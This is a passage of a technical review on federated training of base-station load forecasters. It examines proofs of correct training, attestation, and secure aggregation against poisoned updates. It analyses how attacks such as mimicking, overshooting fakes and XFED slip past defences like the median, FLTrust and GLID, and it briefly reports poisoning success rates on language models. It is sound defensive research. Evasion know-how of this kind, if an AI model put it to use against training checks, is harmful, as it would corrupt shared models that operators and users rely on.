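With two tests, the deposit is about 1.6 times the cost of the stage. The theorem fits a participant that wants to be paid for work it hasn't done. Losing such a small deposit would matter little to a saboteur, who also needs to falsify much less. If a layer's update contains 1,000 values and the module tests two, a station that falsifies a single value has only a one in 500 chance of being caught in that round.

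In *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee of machines repeats the steps instead of the participant. The committee uses secure multi-party computation, which lets the machines jointly calculate on data that none of them can read. Participants commit to their data and results before they learn which steps the committee will repeat. The committee's arithmetic rounds differently from a graphics processor's, so repeating an honest step doesn't give exactly the same answer. *OPFL* therefore measures the normal discrepancy on 100 honest steps and rejects anything clearly larger. With only 20 calibration steps, it wrongly rejected 32.4 percent of honest steps in one test with longer inputs.

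When the committee repeated every step, no attack in the tests succeeded, even when the attacker knew the limits. Repeating only 1 percent of steps takes a hundredth of the computation, but a participant that cheats once then has only a 1 percent chance of being caught, rising to 63 percent if it cheats in 100 rounds. Like the deposits, sampling deters participants who habitually skip work much better than it deters a single act of sabotage.

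An operator auditing its own stations could do without most of this cryptography because it is entitled to their load logs. It could have every station commit to its log before training, then fetch a few logs at random afterwards and repeat the training on an ordinary computer. Auditing every station this way would amount to central training, but occasional audits would take few resources. Cryptographic proofs that keep the logs private are more useful between companies that don't want to share their logs with each other.

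### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here the statement would be that a log matching a certain fingerprint exists, and that the agreed training on that log, starting from the current shared model, produces this update. The station proves it roughly as follows:

1. It expresses the training as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, rounding the parameters to fit. For functions that are awkward to express this way, such as exponentials, it uses a public table of correct inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.
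2. It commits to the log and to the intermediate results of the calculation.
3. It answers random questions about them. In practice it usually derives the questions from its own commitments, so it cannot choose convenient ones and the server need not take part.
4. The server checks the answers, which are far shorter than the calculation.

A few questions are enough because the proof encodes long lists of values as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *k* agree at no more than *k* points. If *k* is a million and the verifier checks a point chosen at random from 10¹⁸ numbers, a false claim passes with a probability of at most one in a trillion. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the "sumcheck" protocol, which uses this property to check a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, each of which halves the number of terms.

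Producing the proof is the slow part because, as Xia and colleagues explain, the arithmetic doesn't suit chips built for machine learning and the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one training step of a 7-billion-parameter language model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, though not all at once, even when training changes only a small add-on to the model.

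The table shows the time to prove one training step, which varies widely with the model and the method. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers language models with a small trainable add-on. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result for an image network. The hardware and the amount of data per step differ, so the times give only a rough idea of scale.

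| Model | Parameters | Time per step | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, one example per step | 61,700 | about 2.4 s | Su and colleagues |
| Recurrent network | 12 million | 70.1 s | Li and Fan |
| Larger image network | 10 million | about 15 min | Liang and colleagues |
| Language model, add-on only | not reported | 16.8–31.2 s | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
| Language models, add-on only | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | Xia and colleagues |

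Checking is quick by comparison. Li and Fan's proof is 165 kilobytes long, and the recipient can verify it in 20 milliseconds.

Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training of a large language model requires too much computation to be practical, but it may be practical for a load forecaster with 5,600 parameters. At 2.4 seconds per example, proving one pass over a year of hourly records would take about six hours for a network eleven times that size. The 2.4 seconds is extrapolated from earlier work, and a station's processor may be slower than the machines these figures are based on. Still, a station that retrains once a week could perhaps produce the proof overnight, but one that retrains every few minutes could not.

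A zero-knowledge proof has an important advantage over attestation, because its validity doesn't depend on the station's hardware or software. Even if a corrupted software release reached every station in the network, it could stop them from producing proofs, but it couldn't make a wrong calculation pass verification.

Proving how well a finished model performs takes less computation than proving how it was trained. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the trainer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. The auditor chooses the data after the commitment so that the trainer can't tune the model to them. In their prototype, which covers the main operations of a language model, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A mobile operator could use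 the same procedure to test a station's model without seeing its parameters. Because this would still be an output test, it would have trouble spotting backdoors and would depend on suitable test data.

### Checking an update the server cannot see

Companies that train a model together may want secure aggregation to keep their individual updates private. A common form uses masks that cancel out when the updates are added. Suppose two stations have values of 1.0 and 0.5 and share a secret mask of 40. The first sends 41.0, the second sends −39.5, and the server adds them to get the correct total of 1.5. If the second station's value were −9, the total would be −8, and the server could detect a problem but not identify which station caused it.

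Proofs of training could in principle ease the conflict between privacy and inspection, because a station could prove that a masked update came from correct training. *EIFFeL*, by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), does something less demanding. The server publishes a test, and every participant proves that its hidden update passes. One such test accepts an update *u* only if it is close enough to a reference update *v*:

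$$\lVert u-v\rVert\le\rho$$

The server takes *v* and the limit ρ from a small public dataset, which plays the part of a root dataset.

EIFFeL hides the updates by secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that are useless on their own. Suppose two stations have the parameters 1.0 and 1.1, which they multiply by 10 to get the whole numbers 10 and 11. The first station picks a random line that equals 10 at *x* = 0, say 10 + 3*x*, and gives three other participants its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 16 and 19. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the 10, but a single point is consistent with any value at *x* = 0. The second station picks 11 + 2*x* and gives the same participants 13, 15 and 17. Each participant adds its two numbers and sends the sum to the server, which receives 26, 31 and 36. These points lie on the line 21 + 5*x*, so the server learns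 that the total is 21, or 2.1 after dividing by 10, but neither of the original values.

The real system uses curves that need more points, so that a group of malicious participants cannot pool theirs to uncover a secret. A round then works like this:

1. Each participant splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the test, among all the others.
2. The others check their pieces and send the server short summaries.
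3. The server combines the summaries, using an error-correcting code to overcome false ones, and rejects every update whose proof fails.
4. The participants add up their pieces of the remaining updates, and the server reconstructs the total.

Some earlier systems could detect a bad update but not remove it, so they had to abandon the round, which would let a single attacker stop the training. EIFFeL can remove bad updates as long as fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious. If between a third and a half are malicious, it can still detect bad updates but not remove them.

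With 100 participants, a tenth of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds and 13.3 megabytes of traffic per participant when each update contained 1,000 numbers. With 10,000 numbers, it took 20.5 seconds and 132 megabytes. The forecaster, with 5,600 parameters, falls between these two sizes. At 5,000 numbers, the traffic was 65.8 megabytes, about three thousand times the size of the update. A base station with a fibre connection could handle that, and a smaller group would need much less. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed larger models to reach these figures, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7 points.

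But EIFFeL proves only that an update passes the test, so it can't catch a harmful update that the test accepts. Su and colleagues optimised attacks against the distance rule above, and up to 89.5 percent of them succeeded on a small image network, compared with 100 percent without any check. On two language models the highest rates were 32 and 7 percent. These rates are based on a lenient criterion, which counted an attack as successful if it turned one correct prediction into a wrong one when the update was applied on its own instead of averaged with others. Even so, a rule that accepts every update within a certain distance can accept a harmful one.

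Hiding the updates also limits the choice of rule. EIFFeL can run any test that uses one update at a time, but the median and Krum need comparisons between participants' updates. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain why these comparisons take a lot of computation on hidden values. A sorting program normally takes different steps depending on the numbers, and those steps would reveal something about them, so a private version has to do as much work every time as in the worst case.

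Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by letting the server see every update. The server filters the updates by direction and publishes a proof that it filtered and averaged them correctly, without revealing the updates or which ones it rejected. Producing and checking the proof took minutes. The scheme protects operators against a dishonest server and hides their updates from rival operators, but not from the server.

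Some designs that promise both privacy and protection from poisoning have failed to provide the privacy. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, analysed ShieldFL, in which two servers compare encrypted updates with a baseline, such as the previous round's combined update. The first server adds random noise before the second one decrypts, but it adds the same noise to the update and the baseline. If the update is 0.5, the baseline 1.0 and the noise 37, the second server gets 37.5 and 38.0, and can subtract them to find that the update is 0.5 below the baseline.

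By repeating this for every participant, the second server learns all the differences between updates. If it obtains one update, for example from a single dishonest participant, it can work out the rest. Using separate noise would stop the leak but make the comparison wrong. Wu and colleagues report that two similar schemes also leak, and propose a version that adds noise to the results of the comparison instead. Their version still requires that the two servers don't collude, and it doesn't guarantee a correct result if one of them is malicious.

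Protected hardware at the server is one way around the conflict. Zhang and colleagues mention a system called SEAR, in which participants request attestation from the server's protected area before sending it their encrypted updates. A program inside could decrypt the updates, apply any rule to them and release only the result. The companies would have to trust the hardware, but it could be kept in a guarded data centre.

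Radio transmission can also hide individual updates. In over-the-air aggregation, stations transmit at the same moment on the same frequency and represent each parameter by the strength of the signal. The signals add up in the air, so the receiver measures the total directly and never has the individual values. This saves radio capacity, because a hundred stations need no more airtime than one. Small cells can use this method if they reach a macro station by radio, but not if they connect by cable. A hostile station can increase its weight in the total by transmitting more strongly. Proofs help less here than elsewhere. A station could send one over a separate digital link, but the receiver couldn't confirm that the station had transmitted the update that the proof describes.

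### Correct training on false measurements

None of these methods lets the server check whether the training data are true. Su and colleagues state that a participant who follows the procedure on poisoned data will pass. Their tests caught attackers who changed the labels, but only because the attackers did so after committing to their data. Sentinel has the same gap because it protects the log only from the moment the program loads it. Data from a broken load counter or from phones that report false channel readings would pass every check.

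Proof of correct training does narrow an attacker's options. For the one-parameter forecaster, which multiplies the current load *x* by θ, the best fit to a log is

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_t x_t\,x_{t+1}}{\sum_t x_t^2}$$

Loads cannot be negative, so no log has a best-fit θ of −9, and a station that must prove it found the best fit cannot send that value. It can still send 0.5, because a made-up log that alternates between 100 and 27 units gives almost exactly that θ.

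Limiting attackers to false data has some value, since false data did much less harm than falsified updates in the simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The agreed statement can also include limits on the data, for example that every load lies between zero and the cell's capacity, and the number of records, which would otherwise go unchecked in weighted averaging. But a proof would not have stopped Fang and colleagues' flipped channel readings, which did serious damage without anyone tampering with the training.

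### Hardware within an attacker's reach

Attestation is also weaker where strangers can physically reach the equipment. Zhang and colleagues state that Sentinel doesn't directly defend against physical attacks, though it might detect some of them as unusual behaviour. Makers of protected processors also commonly exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

In 2025, security researchers showed why this exclusion matters. With physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment attached to its memory, they extracted secrets from the protected areas of widely used processors, including keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report of a correct training run that never took place. The demonstrations involved server processors, so they don't prove that a particular base station is vulnerable, but they show that a signature from protected hardware is weaker evidence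 when an attacker has had physical access to the device. This is a concern for femtocells, which may spend years in the homes of people the operator doesn't know.

A careful operator could contain the damage. If it registers each station's attestation key separately, it can cancel a missing device's key, just as it would its certificate. Liang and Zhang note that network designs with centralised processing reduce the risk of physical attack. An operator with such a network could also run each cell's training at a guarded site, leaving little more than the radio on the exposed mast. Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this problem, since opening the case doesn't help anyone prove a false calculation, though it does let them tamper with the measurements.

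### Signing the measurements too

Supporters of proof can reply that the data should carry signatures too. Zhang and Muhr assume that an authorised person or body has signed each record, as a hospital might sign a medical record. In their scheme, the protected module checks every signature before training. It also chooses which record the participant trains on, so the participant cannot pick records that suit it.

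The component of a base station that counts traffic could sign each hour's load as it records it, with a key that the training software cannot use. A proof of training could then include a check of the signatures, so the invented log that alternates between 100 and 27 would fail. An intruder who controlled only the training software could no longer falsify past loads. Leaving out hours would also be harder, because an hourly log has a known number of entries. But the operator would have to decide how to treat gaps, since stations that have not been tampered with also lose records.

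With signatures, the operator has to trust the counter instead of the training program. A faulty counter signs wrong numbers, and someone who has opened the case may be able to feed it false signals or extract its key. Channel estimation is harder to protect because the readings come from phones that the operator doesn't own. A phone's signature would help trace a false reading to its sender, but it wouldn't guarantee that the reading is correct.

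An attacker can also poison a forecast without falsifying anything. If a group of phones downloads large files at 3 a.m. every night, the load is real, and the station correctly records it and trains on it. The forecast will then be wrong on the first night the phones stop, even though every signature and proof was valid.

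## Whether an attack can be told from honest differences between cells

Unless a station can prove how it computed its update, the server has to judge the update by its values. An honest station serving a stadium can send values as unusual as those from a fake station. Researchers have proved how much error this must cause in the worst case. Their experiments, including one on real cellular traffic, show more roughly how much harm attackers can do in practice.

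### Two groups of cells, either of which could be lying

Suppose ten stations train a one-parameter version of the forecaster, and the server knows that at most two of them are bad. Six residential cells send 1.0, two stadium cells send 1.4 and two office cells send 0.6. If the stadium updates are fake, the honest mean is 0.9. If the office updates are fake, it is 1.1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases and cannot tell which case it is in. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is therefore 1.0, which is off by 0.1 either way. If the stadium and office cells sent 1.8 and 0.2 instead, that error would be 0.2.

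The error in the example equals the minimum that Bareilles and colleagues proved for a single round. The eight honest values have a variance of 0.03. With two attackers in ten, the squared error must be at least a third of that variance, or 0.01, so the error must be at least 0.1.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a similar limit for a whole training run. Let δ be the share of bad stations, and let ζ² be the most that honest stations' gradients may differ, measured as their average squared distance from their mean. For every training method, there is some set of honest stations within these limits for which the final model θ has

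$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2\ \ge\ c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Here *f* is the honest stations' average error and *c* is a fixed constant. The gradient is zero at the best possible model, so training must stop short of that model. Doubling the share of bad stations doubles the minimum, and doubling the distances between honest gradients quadruples it. More rounds of training don't help, because the server lacks information that extra computing can't supply. This is a worst case, though, and the cells of a particular city may be easier.

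According to *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026), no method can be robust to attacks without some limit on the honest differences between cells.

A fixed limit such as ζ² is unrealistic for load forecasting. When training minimises squared errors, honest gradients generally move further apart as the shared model gets worse. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) therefore lets the honest differences grow with the size of the average gradient:

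$$\text{honest differences}\ \le\ G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Under this assumption, every method breaks down once the share of attackers reaches 1/(2 + *B*²), instead of one half. This threshold is a third if *B*² is 1 and a fifth if *B*² is 3.

Longer logs solve part of the problem. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculated the honest differences for regression, the kind of task that load forecasting is, instead of assuming a limit. They found that *B*² shrinks in proportion to the number of records, as does the error due to noise in those records. With enough records, a good aggregation rule can therefore cope with any share of attackers below one half. But the guaranteed error still includes a term proportional to

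$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{|H|^2}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{j\in H}\lVert\theta_i^*-\theta_j^*\rVert^2$$

where *H* is the set of honest stations and θᵢ* is the best model for station *i* alone. If the values in the example are the cells' own best parameters, Γ for the eight honest cells is 0.06, whether they have logged a week or ten years. The proofs also assume that every station draws fresh records in each round and that all stations' inputs vary to the same degree. Real stations reuse their logs, and a stadium's load varies far more than a residential street's, so an operator shouldn't count on the full benefit.

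### Attackers who copy an honest station

An attacker can exploit honest differences without sending any unusual values. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, the bad participants all copy the same honest participant, giving that participant far too much influence. If two fake participants copied a stadium cell every round, their updates would match those of an honest station. The server could reject exact copies, but the attackers could vary them slightly.

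Karimireddy and colleagues tested four rules for combining updates with 25 participants, five of them bad, on images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images so that each honest participant held only a few kinds of digit. Accuracy was 92.7 percent with the plain mean and 91.5 percent with centred clipping, but 64.3 percent with the median and 37.3 percent with Krum. When every participant had a similar mix of digits, accuracy stayed above 90 percent with all four rules.

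The median also made the model worse when nobody was attacking, as it did in Malkani's test on skin images. In a test where some digits were much rarer than others, the model scored 80.4 percent with the median and 98.8 percent with the plain mean, because with the median it learned only the most common digits. A load forecaster trained this way could likewise work well for residential streets but be useless for stadiums.

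Other papers describe the same weakness. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum may switch between groups of honest participants, or mistake a false update placed centrally among them for the consensus. *ProDiGy* (2025) finds that most defences weaken considerably when participants' data differ, because attackers can hide among the differences between honest updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that the server put the updates into random groups, average each group, and apply its usual rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance, but one bad update spoils its pair, so the share of bad inputs can double. When the server used the median as its rule, pairing raised accuracy to 78.6 percent under the mimic attack and to 95.6 percent in the test without attackers.

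The lower bound can also be avoided if one model suits every station perfectly. All the honest gradients are then zero at that model, so honest updates converge near the end of training and false ones stand out. A forecaster might come close to this because its inputs include the load at the same hour on earlier days, so a single model could in principle learn to recognise both a stadium's pattern and a street's. It isn't clear that 5,600 parameters are enough for this.

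In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), each participant keeps its own final layer and shares only the earlier ones. The error bound then has no permanent term for differences between participants. This seems a good fit for base stations, since the operator wants a forecast for each cell and does not need identical models. It works only if the same early layers suit every cell, and a false update to those layers would still reach all the cells.

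### Fake stations in Milan

In the most relevant experiment, Zhang and colleagues used internet traffic data from Milan to test nine aggregation rules against six attacks. The data divide the city into 10,000 squares, about 235 metres on each side, and the researchers treated each square as one base station. They chose 100 stations at random. For their own attack, they made 20 percent of the participants fake, and for the five older attacks, they assumed the attacker had hacked 20 percent.

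Their attacker has the initial model and the current shared model, but it has no traffic records or honest updates and doesn't know which rule the server uses. In each round, all the fake stations send the same update, which overshoots the attacker's base model.

The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues recorded any error above 100 as 100.

| Rule | No attack | Five older attacks | New attack |
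|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.211 | 0.698 to 100 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.211 to 0.217 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.211 to 0.239 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 to 100 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 0.213 | 0.934 to 100 | 100 |
| FABA | 0.219 | 0.623 to 100 | 100 |
| FLAIR | 0.216 | 0.228 to 100 | 100 |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.211 to 0.212 | 72.4 |

The older attacks barely affected the median and the trimmed mean, but the new one defeated both. FLTrust, the ninth rule, also reached the cap. FABA removes the updates furthest from the mean, and FLAIR uses each station's past behaviour. FoolsGold gives less weight to stations whose updates resemble one another, which should have suited it to identical fakes, but it failed too.

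The error depended heavily on the share of fake stations. With the median, the error under the new attack was 0.229 at 5 percent fake stations and 0.258 at 10 percent, but it reached the cap at 20 percent. At 30 percent, the older attacks also made the median fail, with errors between 6 and 100.

The median can fail with 20 percent fakes even though it never leaves the range of honest values. If 20 stations in 100 send values above all the others, the median moves from the middle of the honest values to about their 62nd percentile, and the honest stations start the next round from there. If their values also spread out as the model gets worse, as the theory for squared errors suggests, each shift allows a larger one. Above some share of attackers, the drift could exceed the correction from honest training. The jump between 10 and 20 percent looks like a threshold of this kind.

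However, drift alone doesn't explain an error above 100. The attack pulls the shared model towards a fixed base model, and the pull disappears once the shared model gets there. Either the base model itself forecasts that badly, or the training became unstable.

The experiment also provides less evidence about unusual cells than its setting suggests. Without an attack, the median and the plain mean had the same error to three decimal places, so honest differences between these 100 squares added almost nothing to the median's error on average. In a later version of the study, about digital twins, Zhang and colleagues report that the median had a higher error than the mean after a period of updating (0.296 against 0.266). They attribute this to differences in the data, which they say led the median to discard too many participants. But almost every error in their table differs from the corresponding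 one for the earlier stage by exactly 0.015, up or down, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of real differences.

### Why the fakes passed a test for outliers

GLID, short for global-local inconsistency detection, is the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose. The server handles each parameter separately:

1. It calculates the mean of the stations' values and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.
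2. It marks any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as malicious and gives it no weight.
3. It averages the remaining values, giving less weight to those further from the mean.

GLID failed under the new attack. Its error was 72.4, about 340 times the error without an attack, and no operator could use such a forecast. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a sign of resilience because the other rules' errors reached 100.

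Simple arithmetic shows that step 2 cannot catch so many identical fakes. Suppose every honest station sends *h*, and a share *p* of the stations are fakes that all send *a*. The mean is *h* + *p*(*a* − *h*), so the fakes lie (1 − *p*)|*a* − *h*| away from it. The standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) · |*a* − *h*|. The distance in standard deviations is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)\,|a-h|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|a-h|}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

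For *p* = 0.2 this is √(0.8/0.2) = 2. The false value *a* cancels out, so the fakes are two standard deviations from the mean however extreme *a* is. They both pull the mean towards themselves and widen the standard deviation. A limit of three standard deviations catches them only if they make up less than 10 percent of the stations. If the honest values differ, the standard deviation is wider still and the fakes stand out even less.

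For example, the values sent by the five stations (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −9) have a mean of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 4.0, so the −9 is two standard deviations from the mean and passes. Step 3 then reduces its weight from a fifth to about a seventeenth, which gives a result of 0.41. That is better than the plain mean of −1.0 but much worse than the median of 1.0. If the attacker sent −9,000 instead, GLID would return about −530.

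In a further step of the published method, the server converts the two limits into percentiles by ranking them among the stations' values. This cannot fix the test, because ranking preserves order, so a value that lies between the limits before the conversion still lies between them afterwards. At most, the conversion might remove the single highest or lowest value, depending on how the server treats the ends of the list.

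The percentile step therefore doesn't explain why GLID did so well against the older attacks, several of which drove the plain mean to the cap. The weights in step 3 don't explain it either, because these attacks scaled their updates up a thousandfold, and cutting the weight of identical fakes from a fifth to a seventeenth would do little against that.

One possible explanation is that GLID's default results came from a fixed percentile cut, though Zhang and colleagues do not say so. In another of their tests, the server kept only the values between the 30th and 70th percentiles, and the error under the new attack was 72.382, compared with 72.383 for GLID with its default settings. Such a cut removes 30 percent of the values at each end, easily enough to eliminate a fifth of the stations.

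Other figures are hard to reconcile. A mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. But for GLID under the new attack, the reported mean squared error is 27.5 and the mean absolute error is 72.4, the square of which is more than 5,200. Keeping only values between the 20th and 90th percentiles reportedly defeated all five older attacks, although it would leave half the false values in place wherever they were the highest.

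Zhang and colleagues' later digital-twin version cannot settle these doubts, because its results are not an independent confirmation. Its main table repeats the comparison, and every mean absolute error below the cap in both versions is exactly 0.070 higher in the later one. Separate training runs would not normally differ by the same amount each time.

### Whether a limit on length would be enough

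None of these tests includes the obvious countermeasure of shortening any update that is too long. The new attack looks vulnerable to it because the attack's strength comes from the overshoot factor. This factor starts at 10, and the published procedure raises it whenever that moves the fakes further from the shared model. A larger factor always does, so it climbs towards 20. Shortening the fakes' updates to the length of an ordinary honest one would remove most of that advantage.

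In the example with five stations, the current shared value is 1.0, so the honest changes are 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the false one is −10. With a limit of 0.1, the server shortens the false change to −0.1 and gets a new shared value of 0.98 instead of −1.0. The attacker can repeat this every round. If honest training closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round, the value settles at about 0.67. If it closes half the gap, the value settles at about 0.93.

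A length limit would therefore probably prevent a collapse but leave a smaller, lasting error. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started the factor at 1 instead of 10. The median's error was 0.501, far below the cap but still more than twice the error without an attack.

Honest differences between cells make the limit hard to choose. A tight limit also shortens the stadium cell's honest update, while a loose one lets the attacker's update change the model more. Toso and colleagues cite work showing that a fixed limit can undo the guarantee of an otherwise robust rule, and that the limit should adapt to the updates. The limit is also hard to choose in centred clipping, because the right value depends on how widely the honest updates spread. Karimireddy and colleagues nevertheless found that a simple setting worked well in all their tests, and recommend the method for practical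 use.

### False readings at every station

In their channel-estimation study, Fang and colleagues also tested four aggregation rules with a fifth of the phones sending flipped readings. When the hostile phones all targeted one station, the median protected the model but the plain mean did not. Their own rule, StoMedian, did about as well as the median. For each parameter, it fits a bell curve around the median of the stations' values and uses the curve to filter those values. Without an attack, the model also improved faster from round to round with StoMedian than with the median, which was the slowest of the four rules.

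When the hostile phones were spread across all the stations, every rule failed. Each station was training on a mixture of true and false readings, so the updates were probably all wrong in much the same way. Comparing updates can't expose an attack that affects every station alike, even if the cells are otherwise identical.

Fang and colleagues dealt with this by filtering the readings before training. Each station measures the current shared model's error on every reading, removes those with unusually large errors, and replaces them with copies of trusted readings. With the filter, the model withstood all three kinds of false reading they tried.

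A reading can produce a large error either because it is false or because the model was not trained on such conditions. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may discard new features the model ought to learn, and that they did not study cells whose data differ strongly. They consider such differences unlikely in their setting because small stations cover confined areas. That is more plausible for radio conditions within one district than for load, which can follow very different patterns at a stadium and in the next street.

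### Attackers who never communicate

In principle, the fakes in Milan could have been detected because their updates were identical. XFED, an attack described by Mouri and colleagues, does not leave this clue because each hacked participant shifts its own honest update, so the false updates all differ. The shift is most effective in the direction opposite to the honest change. Each participant uses how far the shared model has been moving between rounds to estimate how large a shift will pass as normal.

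The table shows by how many percentage points the more effective version of the attack lowered accuracy when a fifth of the participants were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was about 93 to 95 percent on the handwritten digits and 80 to 87 percent on the photographs.

| Rule | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
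| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 63.2 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |

The median and MultiKrum limited the damage far better than clipped clustering and FLAME, two more recent defences. Clipped clustering shortens long updates before grouping them, so its poor results are a reason not to rely on a length limit when the attacker deliberately sends updates of ordinary length. With only 5 percent of participants malicious, the attack could break five of the newer defences on the digits data. Mouri and colleagues suggest MultiKrum for a server that has no trusted data, provided that fewer than 20 percent of participants are malicious. They disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that the plain mean gives enough protection.

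In both of these tests the participants had similar data, so the ordinary variation between honest updates was enough to hide the attack, even without a stadium cell. When Mouri and colleagues made the participants' data differ more, the attack lowered accuracy by fewer points. This isn't reassuring, because accuracy without an attack had also fallen, which left less accuracy for the attack to remove.

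None of XFED's data came from base stations, and all six tasks were classification. An equivalent attack on a load forecaster would presumably push its forecasts consistently too high or too low by an amount that looked normal. The size of that error would depend on how much honest stations' updates vary.

### What old traffic from one city cannot show

The Milan records aren't enough to determine how much honest stations vary. They cover two months at the end of 2013, before 5G, and give traffic by square instead of by station. A real station may serve several squares or only part of one, so its load could be smoother or more erratic than any in the experiment. Two months is also too short to show how updates change with the seasons, new equipment, or events like a cup final, when an honest update is most likely to look like an attack.

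Zhang and colleagues report average errors over the whole group. If a defence ignored three stadium cells in a group of a hundred, the average might not show it. They don't report how many honest stations each rule rejected, or which ones. An operator would need that information before letting a rule discard updates automatically.

The simulation also starts with the fake stations already in the training group, so it doesn't show how likely they are to get in.

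## Whether a trusted reference holds for cells it was not drawn from

A trusted reference lets a server evaluate an update without relying on a majority of stations that may be fake. But this assumes that a change that improves forecasts at the reference cells also improves them elsewhere. An operator can audit only some of its cells, so the server will mostly be evaluating updates from stations whose records nobody has checked.

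### An honest stadium cell with a score of zero

Suppose a forecaster has two parameters. The first controls how closely the forecast follows the last hour's load, and the second how sharply the forecast rises when an event begins. The operator has audited only residential cells, whose logs contain no events, so training on the root dataset gives the update (1, 0).

Suppose the trusted reference update points along (1, 0). An honest stadium cell, whose model must respond more sharply to events, sends (−0.2, 1). The cosine between its update and the reference is about −0.2, so FLTrust gives the update a trust score of 0 and excludes it. An attacker who wants the operator to underestimate crowds sends (0.9, −0.4), which gets a trust score of about 0.91.

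If the only other participant is a residential station that sends (1, 0), FLTrust's combined update is about (0.96, −0.19). The plain mean of the same three updates is (0.57, 0.20), which moves the second parameter in the right direction for the stadium. FLTrust has made the forecaster less responsive to events, even though nobody had tampered with the reference and the server followed the rule exactly.

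Adding stadium records to the root dataset helps only if there are enough of them. For a single training step, the server's update is the average of the residential and stadium updates, weighted by their shares of the records.

| Stadium share of root dataset | Server's update | Residential score | Stadium score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 25% | (0.7, 0.25) | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
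| 50% | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The stadium gets no weight until its records make up about 16 percent of the root dataset, and at 25 percent the attacker still scores about five times as high as the stadium. The stadium's records also have to include events. If it holds 25 events a year with four busy hours each, only 100 of the year's 8,760 hours are event hours. A random sample of 100 records would contain about one of them, so the operator would have to pick event hours deliberately.

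### How much bias FLTrust tolerated

Cao and colleagues tried root datasets of 50 to 500 examples on handwritten digits. A hundred examples were enough to keep the error under attack close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and larger sets helped only slightly. The mix of examples mattered more, which they tested by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. The table gives error rates in percent, first without an attack and then under the attack designed to defeat FLTrust.

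| Share from one class | Digits | Motion readings | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the full data | 5 / 6 | 4 / 5 | 18 / 20 |
| 40% | 6 / 8 | 6 / 6 | 18 / 27 |
| 60% | 8 / 13 | 6 / 9 | 21 / 68 |
| 80% | 11 / 90 | 7 / 48 | 90 / 90 |
| 100% | 80 / 90 | 48 / 48 | 90 / 90 |

The 40 percent row is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that stadiums can make up a far larger share of the root dataset than of the network. The 80 percent row is more worrying. On the motion readings, the error was only 7 percent without an attack but 48 percent under attack, so an operator checking the model in normal times would have seen little wrong.

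Mouri and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on the Purchase data, a set of shopping records with 100 classes. They used their own attack and made a fifth of participants malicious. As the share of the root dataset from one class rose from 10 to 90 percent, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9 to 60.2 percent. The attack reduced accuracy by 8.8 percentage points at the lowest share and 17.1 at the highest, so accuracy under attack fell from about 65 to 43 percent. Much of the loss without an attack came as the class's share rose from 50 to 70 percent, which lowered accuracy from 68.5 to 61.9 percent.

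The decline was gentler than on the photographs, even though the root dataset must have left out most classes. Of its 100 examples, 90 came from one class, so the other ten could cover at most ten more classes out of 99. This result is encouraging for an operator that cannot audit every type of cell.

But the test doesn't include a cell like the stadium's. Mouri and colleagues gave the participants similar data, so every honest update reflected a similar mix of classes. In most of Cao and colleagues' tests, each participant's data leaned towards one class but generally included the others. Both papers also report accuracy over all test examples, which could hide a large drop in accuracy for one small group.

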